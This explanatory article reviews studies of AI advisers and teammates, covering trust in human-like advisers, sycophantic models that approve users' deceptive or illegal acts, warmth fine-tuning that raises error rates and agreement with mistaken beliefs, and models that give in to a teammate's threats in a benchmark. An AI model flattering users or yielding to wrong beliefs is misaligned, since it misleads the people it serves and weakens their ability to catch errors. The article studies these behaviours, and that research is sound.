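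The friendly style raised ratings of how human the adviser seemed by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photo raised them by 0.20 points. The name made almost no difference. No feature or combination of features significantly changed cognitive or affective trust. However, people who saw the adviser as more human also tended to trust it more (correlations of 0.59 for affective trust and 0.39 for cognitive trust).

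Reani and colleagues conclude that human-like features affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. Alternatively, some people may like chatbots in general and rate any of them as both human-like and trustworthy. The lack of a direct effect doesn't settle which explanation is right. Even if the correlation with affective trust were entirely causal, switching to the friendly style would raise affective trust by only about 0.12 points, which an experiment of this size would detect a little less than half the time.

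Participants also rated how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. In the regressions, each extra point of cognitive trust was associated with a drop of about 0.36 points in perceived risk on a seven-point scale. Affective trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk, by about 0.1 points, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for financial knowledge. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of trust reduce perceived risk, but these regressions support that only for cognitive trust.

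Responses to a human-like adviser also depended on financial knowledge. Among people who said they knew little about investing, those who found the adviser more human-like had more cognitive trust in it and, through that trust, perceived slightly less risk. This effect was weaker among people who said they knew a lot, and for them human-likeness was also directly linked to higher perceived risk. A human-like adviser may therefore reassure the people least able to check its advice. The effects were small, though, and all the factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

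The experiment didn't record whether anyone would have followed the recommendation, or compare good recommendations with bad ones. Someone who sees less risk in an investment is probably more willing to make it, but that doesn't show whether they can pick good ones.

### Praise and agreement

An AI can also please people by agreeing with them. Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 models and human respondents judged users' actions. The models approved 49% more often than the humans, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. If humans approved of 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60.

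Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict or to repair it. According to the 2025 preprint, people in two of the experiments also trusted the sycophantic AI more than a less agreeable one, rated its responses more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

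The sycophantic AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which the preprint suggests as a reason for the change in attitude. People who read these replies therefore had less information for judging their own behaviour, yet they preferred the sycophantic AI.

A conflict between friends has no agreed correct answer, so researchers can't calculate how well people told good advice from bad. The loss is easier to measure in tasks that do have one. Suppose a clinician reads 1,000 scans before seeing the AI's readings and gets 800 right. A candid system agrees with 90% of her correct readings and 30% of her wrong ones. The chance that she is right then rises from 80% to about 92% when the system agrees with her (720 of 780 readings) and falls to about 36% when it disagrees (80 of 220).

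If the system agrees with everything she writes, its agreement leaves the chance unchanged at 80%. She may enjoy the approval and sign off scans more confidently, but she has learned nothing about the scans. If she came to trust the system more, she would only be trusting her own judgment repeated back to her.

### Training language models to be warm

Developers can make a language model warmer by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models released by 2024, including GPT-4o and several smaller ones. They collected real conversations between people and language models and trained the five models on warmer versions of the replies. The rewritten replies had more empathy and validation but were meant to keep the same content.

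The researchers tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four, by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge and 8.6 points on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

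| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Apart from the smallest model on one test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

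Developers can also instruct a model to be warm. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), two models given this instruction also made more errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. When users stated a mistaken belief, error rates rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

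In the example of the 1,000 scans, suppose warmth raises the system's agreement with wrong readings by 11 points, from 30% to 41%. The system would then object to 118 of the clinician's 200 wrong readings instead of 140. She would lose 22 chances to correct herself, even if she were skilled at judging the system's objections.

These experiments tested models' answers rather than people's reactions, so they can't show whether users trusted the warm models more. Newer models may behave differently, and the drawbacks of warmth training may also depend on the training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models more likely to produce harmful content when users tried to manipulate them. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such increase on a simpler test of harmful requests.

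Cheung and Yang asked whether the problem comes from warmth itself or from the conversations used to teach it. To keep the warmth while reducing the harm to safety, they rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. A model that learns warmth mainly from friendly exchanges might also learn to agree, while one that sees warm replies to hostile users might learn to be warm without agreeing. Their work concerns harmful content, so it is unclear whether the same method would preserve factual accuracy.

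### Supportive and contrarian teammates

Sycophantic and warm models affect the person they talk to, but an AI in a team can also change how teammates treat one another. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues put AI teammates into online groups without telling the other members. The analysis covered 905 adults in 572 groups of three.

Participants first worked alone on one of three tasks. They ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a plane crash in the cold, decided how a self-driving car should act when lives were at stake, or invented a film plot. They then discussed the task in a text chat for ten minutes and did it again alone. Everyone in the chat was called Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

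Some groups had three humans, while others had one or two AI members. A supportive AI encouraged people, affirmed their contributions and looked for agreement. A contrarian AI questioned assumptions, challenged the emerging consensus and offered counterarguments. To make the AI members seem human, the researchers had them post at irregular intervals and make occasional small mistakes.

Afterwards, participants completed Edmondson's psychological safety scale and rated their satisfaction with the teamwork. Two raters who didn't know which groups included an AI scored the quality of each discussion. The effects in the table are differences from all-human groups, in standard deviations.

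| Outcome | One contrarian AI | Two contrarian AIs | One supportive AI | Two supportive AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.67 | −0.88 | 0.15 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Discussion quality | −0.86 | Not significant | 0.59 | Not significant |
| Satisfaction with teamwork | −0.41 (not significant) | −0.45 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Individual improvement on the survival task | 0.85 | Not significant | Not significant | 0.62 |

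The drop in psychological safety with one contrarian AI is fairly large, though its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.01 to −0.33. In the film task, the median safety score was 35 out of a possible 49 in groups with one contrarian AI and about 40 in groups with supportive ones. The statistical model allowed the effects to differ between tasks, so depending on how the researchers set it up, the first three rows of the table may describe a single task rather than the average of all three tasks.

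Groups with one contrarian AI had worse discussions, but their human members improved more on the survival task than people in all-human groups. Neither kind of AI significantly improved performance on the other two tasks.

People with two supportive AI teammates also improved more than those in all-human groups, so the gains may not have come from disagreement making people think harder, although Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which dissent improved problem solving. Both kinds of AI used the same knowledge, and participants may have picked up good answers from them. The researchers didn't record which suggestions were correct and whether people accepted them, so better rankings could reflect sharper judgment or a greater willingness to copy a well-informed teammate.

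The experiment also can't separate the effects of disagreement and coldness. Contrarian AIs used more negative and moralising language than people did, while supportive ones used more positive and helpful language. In a statistical analysis, differences in wording explained little of the drop in psychological safety, but the analysis covered only nine features of language. A teammate who disagreed kindly might have had a different effect.

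### What hidden AI teammates can and can't show

Most participants didn't know they were talking to an AI. They labelled AI teammates as AI 31% of the time and human teammates as AI 28% of the time, a sensitivity of only about 0.1. In effect, the experiment measured how people react to agreeable and argumentative teammates they often took to be human.

A participant who thought Kevin was human had a reason to hold back when unsure, because Kevin might think less of them and show it, but someone who knew he was software might shrug off his objections. The experiment also measured how people felt about the team, not their affective trust in Kevin, so it provides little evidence about people's bonds with an AI they know is an AI.

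Yan and colleagues found that the main effects remained when they accounted for how well each participant had detected the AI teammates. This check doesn't replace an experiment in which people know from the start which teammates are AI, because participants guessed only after the discussion, and their guesses were so inaccurate that many of the correct ones must have been luck.

The result may differ when people know which messages come from an AI. In the South Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues, the chat labelled every AI message. An AI that argued against the majority barely changed the juniors' psychological safety, and the seniors often ignored it. Labelling may therefore make an AI's disagreement less threatening and easier to dismiss, but we can't test this by comparing the two experiments because they differed in too many other ways. In the Korean one, for example, the AI was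 often on the junior's side.

### When a correction needs goodwill

A correct objection is useless if nobody listens to it, so there is a case for making an AI warm, even though the evidence on attentive robots and warm language models might suggest making it as cold as possible. A clinician who feels insulted by a curt message may dismiss the flag without looking at the scan, but a friendlier message might get her to look.

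Two studies suggest, but do not show, that people accept more correct objections from a warm AI. In the firefighting game by Webb and colleagues, trust recovered better when the robot explained its refusal, but a refusal is different from an objection. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, a supportive AI improved discussions, but it mostly agreed with people.

Warmth helps overall only if it makes the clinician accept enough additional objections to make up for the errors the warm system doesn't flag. In the example of 1,000 scans, the candid system objects to 140 of the clinician's wrong readings and 80 of her correct ones. If she accepts 30% of its objections, right and wrong alike, she fixes 42 errors and changes 24 correct readings to wrong ones, a net gain of 18 correct readings. The warm system objects to only 118 wrong readings. Assuming it also objects to the same 80 correct ones,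 she would have to accept about 47% of its objections to get the same net gain.

Warmth works much better if it makes her check the objections instead of just accepting them. If she accepted half of the warm system's correct objections and a fifth of its wrong ones, she would fix 59 errors and spoil 16 correct readings, a net gain of 43. These invented numbers illustrate why goodwill helps most when it leads people to recheck the evidence.

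For a direct test, researchers could write a warm and a cold version of each objection that differ only in tone, make some objections correct and others wrong, and tell all participants that the objections come from an AI. If warmth raised acceptance of correct and wrong objections equally, it would only have lowered people's criterion, the amount of persuading they need. If it raised acceptance of correct objections more, and also raised sensitivity, the ability to tell correct objections from wrong ones, the case for warmth would be much stronger. The researchers would also have to check how often a warm model objects at all, since a test with prewritten objections can't show whether warmth makes a model object less often.

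### A colleague who goes quiet

Attention to a teammate can also help the team keep the benefit of what that person knows, because someone who feels hurt or ignored may stop contributing. In a radiology meeting, the clinician who recognises an old scar might keep quiet after a colleague snaps at her. An AI that took her silence for agreement would miss the most useful fact anyone there could offer.

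*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests how 18 recent language models handle such problems. Its benchmark has 240 tasks in eight areas of teamwork. In the 30 tasks on emotional intelligence, a teammate who holds a key fact becomes upset and withdraws. Unless the model responds to the teammate's concern and brings them back into the work, the team is likely to get the answer wrong. The researchers counted only tasks that a model could solve alone when it had all the facts, so that a failure would reflect its teamwork.

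The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 45% of these tests on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 56%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 53%. None of the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, passed more than 17%. In one task, the team combines clues to work out who caused a car crash. All five leading models named the right driver when no teammate went quiet, but when one did, only 20% of runs across all the models tested succeeded.

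Most of these failures seem to happen because the model misses the problem. Across the 18 models, fewer than one in five failures in emotional intelligence came after the model had shown in writing that it recognised the problem. This may underestimate recognition, because a model can recognise a problem without mentioning it. Still, a model that uses kind words whenever a user says they are sad may overlook a colleague who is sad but says nothing.

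In another set of tasks, the models were attentive but too accommodating. A teammate pressed for a particular way of dividing resources and threatened to leave. The leading models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs, but they accepted the teammate's weaker proposal in 81% and reached the best deal for the team in only 14%. Without the pressure, they reached it in 84%. With more time to reason, models scored about 7 points higher on emotional intelligence on average but gave in more often in these conflicts.

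The teammates who went quiet or made threats were scripts, not people, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure anyone's trust. The benchmark can't show whether a person would feel closer to a model that drew them back into the discussion, or would judge its later advice any better. Giving in also did little harm in the conflicts, where the deals averaged 95% of the best possible total. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests in which a teammate pushed for something unsafe. If a clinician argues with a correct flag, the model might hold firm or give in, depending on whether it treats her objection as a safety risk or as an ordinary difference of opinion.
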